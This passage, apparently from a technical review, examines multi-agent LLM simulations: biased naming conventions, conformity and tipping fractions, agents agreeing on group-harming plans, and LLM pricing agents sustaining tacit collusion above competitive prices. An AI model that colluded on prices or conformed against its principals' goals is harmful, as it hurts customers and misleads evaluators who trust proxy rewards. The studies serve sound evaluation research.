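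The points are the proxy reward. Once all agents use the same word, every interaction earns 100 points, whichever word it is. The unwanted outcome is a population-wide bias, in which one of two equally valid words wins more often across repeated runs. Agents reach the same maximum score with or without this bias. A single run cannot reveal it either, because any population that agrees has to settle on one of the words.

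Flint et al. tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (Qwen) on eleven word pairs, with one model per population. Asking a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, because 10,000 agents make 20,000 choices in a round of 10,000 interactions. They instead recorded the probability that the model gave to each word for every possible memory, and simulated agents drew their words from this table. A remembered interaction can take four forms (two possible words from each agent), so an agent that remembers up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories.

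To validate the table, they compared it with 1,000 written answers from Phi-4 for each of 64 memories. The two differed at the 5% significance level for four memories, and chance would produce about three. They also ran whole populations with the real models, and the results closely matched the simulations. This check covered two word pairs for Phi-4, with 50 runs at each population size, and one pair for Llama, with 20. It did not cover GPT-4o or Qwen. The standard error of a share is up to 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 11 with 20, so the check would have missed small discrepancies.

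### Population size and the winning word

In populations of 24 agents, interaction amplified some individual preferences, reversed others and created biases where single agents had none. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference. In populations, Qwen and Phi-4 agents tended to settle on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", a difference that tests of single agents would not have predicted.

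Flint et al. then varied the population size, N. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African", and more strongly as they grew. Across four increasing sizes, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00. The proxy reward could not show this change, because agents that agree earn the same points at every size.

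As in Tanaka's example, the smaller populations also need more runs. It takes about 120 runs to distinguish a share of 0.626 from the 0.5 expected of a fair coin, but usually only six for a share of 0.981.

Population size can also change the direction of a bias. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay", so testing only up to five agents would have shown the opposite preference.

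No single population size was large enough for every case. The outcome became certain with two agents for Llama's choice between "short" and "tall", but not until around 10,000 agents for Qwen's choice between "Black" and "White".

Chance explains much of this pattern, as it does in Tanaka's model of drift. In a large population, the agents' typical response to their memories determines the result. The bias in Tanaka's model is constant, but an agent's preference in these experiments changes with its memory, which is how a group can reverse the preference of its members.

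For two of Llama's word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", large populations often failed to agree within 1,000 rounds. Agents lose points for mismatches, so in these cases the proxy reward itself falls as the population grows.

### What the mean-field equation predicts

To find out where very large populations end up, Flint et al. derived a mean-field equation, which ignores chance. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

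dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The term −x_k removes agents whose memory changes when they interact, and the double sum adds those whose new memory is k. Every P_k(i, j) comes from the table of word probabilities, so the calculation requires no further calls to the language model.

The population can stop changing when every memory contains only one word. Flint et al. tested whether each such consensus was stable by computing the largest eigenvalue of the equations linearized around it. This eigenvalue is the growth rate of the fastest-growing small disturbance, so if it is negative, all small disturbances die out.

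| Model and words | Eigenvalue at consensus on the first word | Eigenvalue at consensus on the second word | Stable consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "White"/"African" | −0.62 | −0.92 | Both words |
| Llama, "White"/"African" | +0.43 | −0.45 | "African" only |
| Llama, "less"/"more" | +0.21 | +0.17 | Neither word |

The last row explains why large Llama populations failed to agree on "less" or "more". In the GPT-4o row, the share of 1.00 describes populations that start with empty memories. Every run began this way, so very large populations followed almost the same path each time and ended on "African". Consensus on "White" is also stable, so a large population that had already agreed on "White" should keep it.

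The equation gives the end point but not the population size at which chance stops mattering. Flint et al. found that size by simulation. A tester can calculate the end point first and then increase N until the simulations reach it. The section on choosing ranges covers this stopping rule.

### Agents that see everyone's opinion

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how the starting point affects opinions. At each step, one agent reads a list of every other agent's opinion and says which of two opinions it supports. The 100 opinion pairs include cats against dogs, gun control and immigration. Agents have no memory and earn no points, so the study has no proxy reward. The outcome is the opinion most agents end up with. De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what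 it would choose from an even split, so their standard is the population's own tendency rather than a designer's goal.

They tested nine models: two sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Let m be the lead of opinion A, its share of the agents minus the share of opinion B. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

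P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[b(m + h)]}

The majority force b measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The bias h measures their preference for A, and a bias of 0.1 has the same effect as seeing A ahead by ten percentage points.

Suppose there is no bias and 60% of agents support A, so m is 0.2. If b is 1.5, the next agent chooses A with about 65% probability, so the majority tends to grow until it levels off at about 93%. If b is below 1, the majority shrinks back towards an even split.

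An agent's average new opinion, counting A as +1 and B as −1, is tanh[b(m + h)]. The population therefore stops changing when

m = tanh[b(m + h)]

If b is above 1 and the bias is small, this equation has two stable solutions, one with a majority for each opinion. The majority against the bias is stable as long as the size of h stays below

h_c = √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) artanh √(1 − 1/b)

which is 0.14 for b = 1.5 and 0.27 for b = 2. The stronger the majority force, the stronger the bias that a group can hold out against.

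By this formula, Gemma 3 27B populations could become trapped in a misaligned state on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues started populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured opinion, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. Populations below the boundary mostly kept the disfavoured opinion, while those above it returned to the favoured one. Rewording the prompt in five ways preserved the shape of the curve but changed b and h, sometimes enough to move a pair across the boundary.

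Most of these experiments used 50 agents. For three models and three opinion pairs, De Marzo and colleagues also measured the response curve with 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. As the population grew, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. A stronger majority force and a weaker bias both make a misaligned majority easier to sustain.

In the opinion task, each additional agent adds a line to the prompt and can change how the others respond. A table of probabilities measured with 20 agents could therefore be wrong for 500, and a tester who uses such a table as a shortcut should measure it again at several sizes. The naming game doesn't have this problem because its agents receive the same kind of prompt whatever the value of N, so population size changes only how much chance affects the outcome.

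Larger populations do not always conform more. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four fifths of the agents privately opposed a policy but had instructions to fit in. GPT-4o-mini agents conformed at rates of 55% to 65%, with no trend across groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40. In the simulations in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), populations switch between collective states more sharply as they grow. These findings are compatible because a larger population can switch more abruptly even if its agents conform at the same average rate.

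### Stubborn agents and the tipping fraction

A tester may also want to know how many agents of a different type would change the majority. De Marzo and colleagues extended their equation to include stubborn agents, which always support the same opinion. Let there be z stubborn agents for each regular one, all supporting A. If m is the lead of A among the regular agents, its lead in the whole population is the weighted average

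m_tot = (m + z) / (1 + z)

Regular agents respond to the lead they see, which now includes the stubborn agents, so

m = tanh[b(m_tot + h)]

Rearranging the first equation gives m = (1 + z)m_tot − z, and substituting this into the second gives

(1 + z)m_tot − z = tanh[b(m_tot + h)]

The left side is a straight line in m_tot and the right side is an S-shaped curve. With few stubborn agents, they cross three times, and the lowest crossing is the stable majority for B. As z rises, the two lowest crossings approach each other, meet and disappear, and the population moves to A. When they meet, the line and the curve have the same slope:

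1 + z = b sech²[b(m_tot + h)]

Solving the last two equations together gives the critical z, the ratio of stubborn to regular agents. With no bias, it is 0.098 for b = 1.5 and 0.189 for b = 2. As a share of all agents, z/(1 + z), the tipping fractions are 8.9% and 15.9%. The table adds the effect of a small bias, calculated for this reference.

| Majority force b | Bias of 0.1 towards the stubborn agents' opinion | No bias | Bias of 0.1 against it |
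|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2% | 9% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 10% | 16% | 22% |

A bias equivalent to a ten-point lead changes the tipping fraction from 2% to 16% at b = 1.5, so a tester who wants to predict the fraction has to measure the bias as carefully as the majority force. A stronger majority force makes the population harder to tip but also makes a misaligned majority easier to sustain.

To check the theory, De Marzo and colleagues raised and then lowered the number of stubborn agents among 50 regular ones. The average measured thresholds were close to the predictions. The population switched opinion at different points as the number rose and as it fell, and for some opinion pairs it kept its new opinion even with no stubborn agents left. A configuration's result can therefore depend on which configuration came before it in the sweep. Resetting every run to an even split removes this dependence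 but can hide one of the two stable states, so a tester should start some runs from each majority.

The equation covers a direct contest between two opinions. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied naming games with more alternatives and measured the threshold for a change, meaning the share of committed agents needed to cause it. The study found that a population can be easier to tip than the threshold for one direct change suggests. A high threshold between two conventions therefore does not show that a system is safe if its agents could adopt others. The thresholds also varied with N in smaller populations before settling at a constant value. The study did not test whether a proxy reward tracked an outcome.

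### Agreement on not cooperating

Evaluators may treat agreement among agents as a sign that a team works well. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement and cooperation separately. After every action, each agent answered questions about the situation, the other agents' intentions and its own plans. The measure of agreement, called the alignment score, is the average similarity between different agents' answers, computed with a text-embedding model. Nobody told the agents to raise this score, so it is an evaluator's indicator rather than a proxy reward.

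The score fell as groups grew to ten agents in Shape Factory, where agents make and trade shapes to fill orders, but rose as groups grew from three agents to six and nine in DayTrader. In each of DayTrader's 30 rounds, agents decide whether to invest privately or in a group pool, which returns more in total but splits the return equally. An agent's own earnings are the proxy reward, and investing in the pool is the behaviour that serves the group.

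The table gives the share of investments that went to the pool. These agents had instructions based on theories of human collaboration.

| Model | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.9% | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 56.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 83.8% | 64.3% |

All four models cooperated less with nine agents than with three, while alignment across the task rose. A possible explanation comes from the agents' logs. In one failed run, the agents told one another that they preferred the guaranteed return from private investment. They understood the situation in the same way and agreed on a plan that hurt the group. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing what agents could say.

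Earnings were misleading too. When groups grew from three agents to nine, average wealth among the Claude agents in the table nearly tripled, from 5,143 to 15,005, although the share of investments in the pool fell. Among the GPT-5.5 agents, average wealth fell from 2,737 to 2,075, but sharing the same bonus among more agents could account for 580 of the 662 lost. The top earner in every round after the first received a bonus of 90, split between winners in a tie. Over a session, this adds an average of 870 per agent in a group of three but only 290 in a group of nine.

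Shape Factory has a similar problem because the number of shape types increased with the number of agents, from three types for six agents to four for eight and five for ten. Its alignment score may have fallen because the task became more complicated, not because there were more agents. Researchers who sweep over N have to specify which features of the environment stay constant and which grow with the population.

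### Mixed models, more options and networks

Flint et al. and De Marzo et al. gave every agent in a population the same model. A deployed system may combine several models, and its behavior cannot be predicted from results for each model alone. For example, Qwen populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o populations on "his", but a mixed population would have to be tested to find out which word it would choose.

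In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran naming games with mixed populations. A typical game had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in one family, such as Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Each agent's 20 memory slots were initially filled with its model's own meaningless five-letter label. The games had no points and no correct label, so the study has neither a proxy reward nor an intended outcome. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. With 12 agents from each of two models, the stronger model's label won in 67% of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. The general pattern held as population size N varied from 3 to 24.

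Minegishi and colleagues attribute this influence to how consistently a model repeats the majority label in its memory. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more strongly, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. A tendency to follow the majority in the prompt could explain both results. It would make an agent conform when its prompt lists everyone else's opinions and persist when its memory is full of its own label. Whether a stronger model leads or follows may therefore depend on what the system puts in its prompt.

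The models always had equal shares, so these experiments did not test for a tipping fraction, but the fitted equation suggests one. With two labels, a label spreads when its share multiplied by its model's strength exceeds the same product for the other label. The fitted strengths are 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest, so the larger model's label should tend to spread from any share above 2.52 / (3.44 + 2.52), or 42%. Running enough repeats to allow for chance, at shares between perhaps 20% and 60%, could test this prediction.

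Restricting agents to two fixed options also makes a population look simpler than it is. Agents that abandon one word can only adopt the other. With many options, a population could split into several groups or invent a compromise. Minegishi and colleagues used three labels in most games, but they also limited agents to a fixed list and allowed no free discussion.

Most of these studies also let any agent meet any other. According to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), earlier naming games with language models on networks had used only groups of 16, and nobody had measured a tipping fraction on a network. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied network structure and population size separately. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) treats memory length and network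 structure as jointly influencing whether agents converge or split into local conventions. A tipping fraction measured in a fully connected population with one memory length may therefore not apply to agents that each talk to only a few others.

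## Experiments with agents setting prices

Sellers can also gain by making the same choice, but at their customers' expense. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers all charge a high price without agreeing to. In the experiments below, each seller's profit is the proxy reward and a competitive price is the intended outcome. A regulator or marketplace operator wants that outcome, but a shop owner who tells an agent to maximise profit may not.

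### One market with two reference prices

Most of these studies use the same simulated market. In each period, N sellers set their prices at the same time, and seller i then sells

qᵢ = e^((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ e^((a − pⱼ)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

where pᵢ is its price, a is the quality of the products, μ is how much they differ from one another and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. Profit is (pᵢ − c)qᵢ, where c is the cost of a unit. The usual settings are a = 2, μ = 0.25, a₀ = 0 and c = 1.

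The Nash price, the equilibrium for a single period, is $1.47 with two sellers. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, is $1.92. Between these prices, a price rise by both sellers increases profit but hurts customers, so the rise above the Nash price measures the divergence between the proxy, profit, and the outcome for customers. Above the monopoly price, a further rise also hurts the sellers because too many customers leave, so a very high price is a failure on both the proxy and the outcome.

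### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues introduced this test in 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each price and updates it by trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than the Nash price and to respond to a rival's price cut with several periods of low prices. To check how far this depended on their set-up, Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment over a grid of learning settings, and with more sellers, unequal costs and demand, and random changes in demand. Prices stayed high, though they were lower when all the programs gave less weight to future profits.

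In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learners with two GPT-4 agents. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula, and could not communicate with its rival. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other also mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level, but the one that stressed only long-run profit led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. Trying to avoid a price war was part of the cause, since an agent charged more when the experimenters inserted a plan to avoid one into its notes.

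They also changed the set-up in several ways.

| Change | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random demand | 21 per prompt | Prices still above Nash |
| One better product | 12 per prompt | Both sellers above Nash |
| A different prompt for each seller | 21 | Both above Nash; the seller with the lower-price prompt earned more |
| Instruction to prefer earlier profit | 12 | $1.685, against $1.689 without it |
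| GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt | 21 | $1.79 on average |

These checks are narrow. The random changes in demand moved the Nash and monopoly prices by less than 0.1%, so they could hardly have disrupted anything. Each check also changed only one feature and kept two sellers.

### Patience and information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked which differences between sellers stop them from keeping prices high. In their theory, two sellers charge a high price until one of them cuts it, and then both charge the Nash price forever. Let π_c be a seller's profit while both prices are high, π_n its profit at the Nash price, and π_d its profit if it cuts to the Nash price while its rival's price stays high. The discount factor δ is the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. High prices last only if, for both sellers,

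δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_n)

If the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / [π_d − π_c + ρ(π_c − π_n)]

In the market above, with both sellers at the monopoly price, π_c is 0.338, π_n is 0.223 and π_d is 0.368. The threshold is 0.21, and it rises to 0.73 if the rival notices only one price cut in ten. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain when sellers are short-sighted or rivals are poorly informed.

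To test this, Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt set δ at 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Running each of ten configurations ten times took 2,235 hours of computing in total. Keppo and colleagues then repeated four of the pairings with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. The table gives the price rise above $1.47.

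| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| Both short-sighted | About 0% | −29% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | +7% | +42% |
| Language model and a trained Q-learner that has stopped learning | +2% | Not tested |
| Language model and a Q-learner that is still learning | +8% | Not tested |
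| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | +21% | Not tested |

The theory predicts the direction of the price changes but not their size. A short-sighted seller always cuts its price, so prices in the third row should have fallen to the Nash level, but they fell only about halfway. In the fourth row, two patient sellers should have kept prices high unless the poorly informed one noticed fewer than about 1.4% of its rival's cuts. That seller could still see its own sales drop.

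The GPT-5-mini results also show why testers should measure price and profit separately. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, each earned about 0.24 a period, barely more than at the Nash price. Making one of them short-sighted lowered the price to $2.00 but raised average profit to about 0.33, close to the maximum. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion because prices fell, but a tester who measured collusion by profit would have concluded that it was stronger.

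### Two to five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets of three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They measured every price rise against the two-seller Nash price, although the Nash price falls as more sellers join. The last two columns of the table correct for this using the demand formula.

| Sellers | Price | Rise above the two-seller Nash price | Nash price for this number | Rise above that price | Share of the way from Nash to monopoly price |
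|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | +22% | $1.47 | +22% | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | +36% | $1.37 | +46% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | +11% | $1.33 | +23% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | +3% | $1.31 | +15% | 26% |

Testing only two and three sellers would suggest that adding sellers makes the outcome worse, while testing only two and five would suggest that it helps. A straight line fitted to the four published figures falls by about eight percentage points per seller and misses the peak at three. The result therefore depends on the spacing of the values tested, which the section on choosing ranges discusses. It also depends on the benchmark. Going from two sellers to four halves the published price rise, but the rise is almost unchanged when each group is compared with its own Nash price.

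The price peak can't be inferred from the proxy reward. The demand formula gives each seller a profit of about 0.33, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 in the four markets, so profit falls at every step, while the price rises and then falls.

Two opposing effects could produce such a peak. The monopoly price rises with the number of sellers, from $1.92 for two to $2.10 for five, so a group that still coordinates has a higher price to aim for. But the gain from undercutting also grows. When all sellers charge the monopoly price, a seller can raise its profit by at most about a fifth by cutting its price if there are two sellers, but by 70% or more if there are four. Keppo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

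Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 20-cent difference between two and three sellers. Across ten runs each, the standard deviation of the price was 2.7 cents for two sellers and 1.8 cents for three, so the difference is about 19 standard errors. However, the peak was found with only one model, one prompt and one set of market parameters. The three-seller monopoly price is also exactly $2.00, a round number that a language model might choose anyway. Raising both quality and cost by seven cents would move the monopoly price to $2.07 without changing the incentives, and would show whether the agents' prices move with it.

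The five-seller figure is less reliable. None of those runs met the convergence criterion, so the price in the table is the lowest of the five sellers' final prices, averaged over runs, and the average price must have been higher. The same applies to the pairings with Q-learners. The criterion is also harder to meet in larger groups, because every pair of sellers has to keep its prices close, and five sellers form ten pairs instead of one.

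The fall at four sellers may be specific to the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran four-seller markets with the same parameters and 20 runs per composition. Four Claude Haiku 4.5 agents charged $1.91 on average and four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents charged $2.29, compared with $1.63 for Keppo and colleagues' agents. The prompts and stopping rules also differed between the two studies. Lee let every run continue for 200 periods because a pilot had shown that stopping early would miss late changes in behaviour.

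Lee's results also show that ten runs can be too few. He ran two batches of ten with identical settings. For four agents of a small DeepSeek model, average profit was 4% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level in the first batch and 43% in the second. About half of these markets settled near the Nash price and the rest at higher prices, so each batch's average depended on how many of its runs settled near the Nash price. Ten runs are enough when prices vary by two or three cents, but not when a population can end in either of two regimes.

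### Why diversity is not one factor

Lee mainly studied what happens when the sellers run different models. Besides Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, he used OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The table shows how far each market's profit moved from the Nash level toward the monopoly level, as a share of the gap between them. For mixed markets, it also gives the average of the single-model markets.

| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Average of the single-model markets |
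|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 79% | |
| All Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −15% | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 76% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 48% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 52% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 40% |

Adding a second model raised profits in some markets and lowered them in others. Lee attributes this to the prices at which each model starts and stops. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Both followed their rivals down for about 30 periods and then almost stopped reacting, so a market with two Gemini agents usually settled at a higher price. The differences are uncertain, because none of the mixed-market differences remains significant on Lee's main test after he corrects for seven comparisons, although the difference for the fully mixed market remains significant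 on a second test.

The GPT agents' prices kept drifting. When all four sellers were GPT agents, customers were worse off than under a monopoly, and the sellers earned less than at the Nash price. A tester who looked only at profit would have mistaken this market for a competitive one.

Individual profit did not show which agents caused high prices either. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini kept the price high, but DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more. As in Johnson's overload game, removing the agents with the highest reward would leave the agents causing the problem in place.

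Each difference that weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiments could keep a seller from responding to its rivals. A short-sighted seller has no reason to care about retaliation, a seller without price data may not notice a cut, and a Q-learner does not respond to a rival's attempts to keep prices steady. The 32- and 14-billion-parameter models differed in none of these ways, since they had the same aims and the same data. They took more than twice as long to converge as two equal models, but ended at nearly the same price. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the larger model led and the smaller one followed, based on the agents' written reasoning in one run. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain collusion, though. Once Lee's markets had settled, Gemini answered a rival's new undercut with a cut of its own only 22% of the time, and prices stayed high mainly because the agents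 had stopped changing them.

How a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as which model it chooses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies two sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller takes every sale and the Nash price is close to cost. Agents that chose a price each period from the full price history kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that chose a probability for each price every 25 periods, from summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price. In some mixed pairs, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, which could keep both prices above cost. A later section covers field evidence from German petrol stations, which also concerns whether both local rivals use pricing software.

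"Diversity" therefore combines several factors that a sweep should vary separately, such as patience, access to rivals' prices, type of algorithm and opening price. Their effects may also depend on the number of sellers. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the prompt had the same effect, but prices were lower. He then added a third seller that set its prices at random, and prices fell below the Nash level calculated for a market with such a seller. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the third patient agent had raised prices to the monopoly level. The two experiments also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

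No experiment here varies the number of sellers and their mix at the same time. Keppo and colleagues kept all agents alike when they varied the number of sellers, and used two sellers when they varied the mix. Lee always used four sellers and never tested three of one model with one of another. Testing markets with one, two and three Gemini agents among DeepSeek agents would show whether the outcome changes sharply at some fraction of Gemini agents. Replacing one patient agent with a short-sighted one in markets of three, four and five sellers would show whether the peak at three also occurs in a mixed population.

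## Audits of how simulation results depend on the simulator

A regime boundary found in a sweep may come from how the agents interact or from how the simulation was written. For instance, the price peak that Keppo and colleagues found at three sellers may be partly due to $2.00 being a round number. An audit changes details that should not matter, such as the layout of a prompt, and checks whether the result still holds.

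### One persona in three formats

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited two simulations with models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families, running each condition 30 times. The first simulation is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0.

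Ye and colleagues gave both agents the same persona, a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behaviour, and wrote it as prose, a bulleted list and a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose, 23.0% with the list and 97.0% with the table. The list and the table contain almost the same words, so layout must explain most of the difference between their results. A tester who compared only the prose and the table would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was robust to the persona's format.

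Switching from prose to a list also cut cooperation by 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 35.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 1.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. Other changes had smaller effects on GPT-5.2. Describing the same game in moral terms changed its cooperation by 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt presented past rounds changed it by at most 6.2.

If the program could not read an agent's reply after one retry, it recorded a defection. A format that produced more unreadable replies would therefore lower measured cooperation without changing any agent's strategy, so a tester should count unreadable replies in each condition.

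The study is evidence about how fragile a result can be, but not about divergence between proxy reward and outcome. The agents' payoff is the proxy reward, and cooperation can serve as the outcome, but this game leaves little room for the two to diverge at the level of the pair. If c is the pair's cooperation rate and m is the share of rounds in which exactly one agent cooperates, their average payoff per round is 1 + 2c + m/2. Consistent with this, payoff fell by 1.48 points when cooperation fell by 75.2 percentage points.

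### Amplification and damping

To find out what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues also had each model play alone against four simple programs. One copies its opponent's last move, one plays at random, one always cooperates and one always defects. For each program, they computed the absolute change in the model's cooperation when the persona's format changed, then averaged the four changes to get S_fixed. S_LLM is the absolute change when two copies of the model play each other, both with the new format. The amplification is

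A = S_LLM − S_fixed

A positive value means that the format has a larger effect when the agents interact, and a negative value means that it has a smaller one. The table gives all three quantities in percentage points of cooperation.

| Model | Prose to list: S_fixed | S_LLM | A | Prose to table: S_fixed | S_LLM | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 |
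| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 | +2.2 (not significant) |

Interaction amplified the effect of changing prose to a list for three model families and damped it for one. Changing prose to a table shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation with the simple programs by 59 points, more than the list did, but had little effect when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. Screening prompts on single agents would therefore have flagged the wrong format as the dangerous one. Ye and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model and change, including changes to the game's description and history. Interaction amplified the effect in 9, damped it in 15 and made no detectable difference in 24.

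A also reflects a difference in what the agents were told. A model playing alone read that its opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy, while a model in a pair read that its opponent was another model with the same prompt. GPT-5.2 may have cooperated with its copy partly because of that description. Using the same description in both settings would separate the two effects.

The second simulation places 100 agents on a fixed social network for 15 rounds. Each agent has a fixed opinion on AI regulation and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. There is no proxy reward. The main outcome is assortativity, which is 0 when opinions don't affect who interacts with whom and 1 when agents interact only with those who share their opinion.

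Rewriting the agents' profiles from bullets to prose lowered assortativity by 0.194 for GPT-5.2. Across the two formats, its agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but replied to or reposted the same agent in only 55.1%. The second figure overstates the change because it counts ordinary posts, which have no target, as disagreements. Making agents active in 50% of rounds instead of 30% raised GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.068. Which detail matters more can depend on the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the profile rewrite changed assortativity by 0.002 and the increase in activity changed it by 0.103.

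Ye and colleagues did not vary the number of agents or mix different models, so they did not test whether a boundary in size or composition shifts when the format changes. The closest evidence is from De Marzo and colleagues, who found that rewording the prompt moved some opinion pairs across a boundary.

### The audit card

Ye and colleagues turned their method into a form, the Social Simulation Audit Card. The researcher first states the claim and what would count as preserving it. She then lists the details she could change and sorts them by whether they correspond to something meaningful in the situation she is modelling. For a claim about echo chambers, the number of like-minded neighbours an agent starts with is meaningful, but the layout of its profile is not. Before seeing any results, she registers the changes she will test, the number of runs and the tolerance. Afterwards, she reports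 the size and uncertainty of each effect and limits the claim accordingly.

The card allows four verdicts. A claim is robust if it survives every change tested and the tests have enough coverage and precision. It is scope-limited if it holds only under some of the meaningful conditions, implementation-sensitive if a meaningless change overturns it, and inconclusive if the tests are not enough to settle the question. Ye and colleagues found the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive. They judged the claim that their network produces echo chambers inconclusive, because they had measured changes in assortativity without specifying how much assortativity counts as an echo chamber.

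The card would also work for a sweep. Suppose a tester claims that proxy and outcome diverge above 50 agents. She could decide in advance that the claim holds if the boundary stays between 40 and 60 agents under every prompt format. Without such a tolerance, people could dispute afterwards whether any shift in the boundary refutes the claim.

One step is harder for AI agents than the card suggests, because a prompt's layout is meaningless in a model of human society but is a real feature of a deployed AI agent. If the designers control the prompt, they should test the exact version they will use. If customers write their own prompts, the population will contain several formats, and the share of each format becomes part of the population's composition. Ye and colleagues always gave both players the same format, so mixed pairs remain untested.

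### A size effect that may come from the survey

The card covers the simulation but leaves out how researchers measure its results, which can create a size effect by itself. Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, ran 595 simulations of a social network with randomly chosen settings. They varied seven factors:

- the number of agents (64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096)
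- the base model (four small open models)
- the type of network (random or with a few highly connected agents)
- whether agents with similar opinions started near one another
- whether agents saw their own earlier survey answers
- whether a biased news account was present
- the shares of 25 personality types, each a version of the base model trained on a different group of social-media users

The study's outcomes are the agents' answers to a yes-or-no or two-choice question and a classifier's accuracy at telling their conversations from human ones. It has no proxy reward. For each factor, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues computed η², the share of an outcome's variance that the factor explains alone, much like a first-order Sobol index. The table gives the two strongest factors for each outcome.

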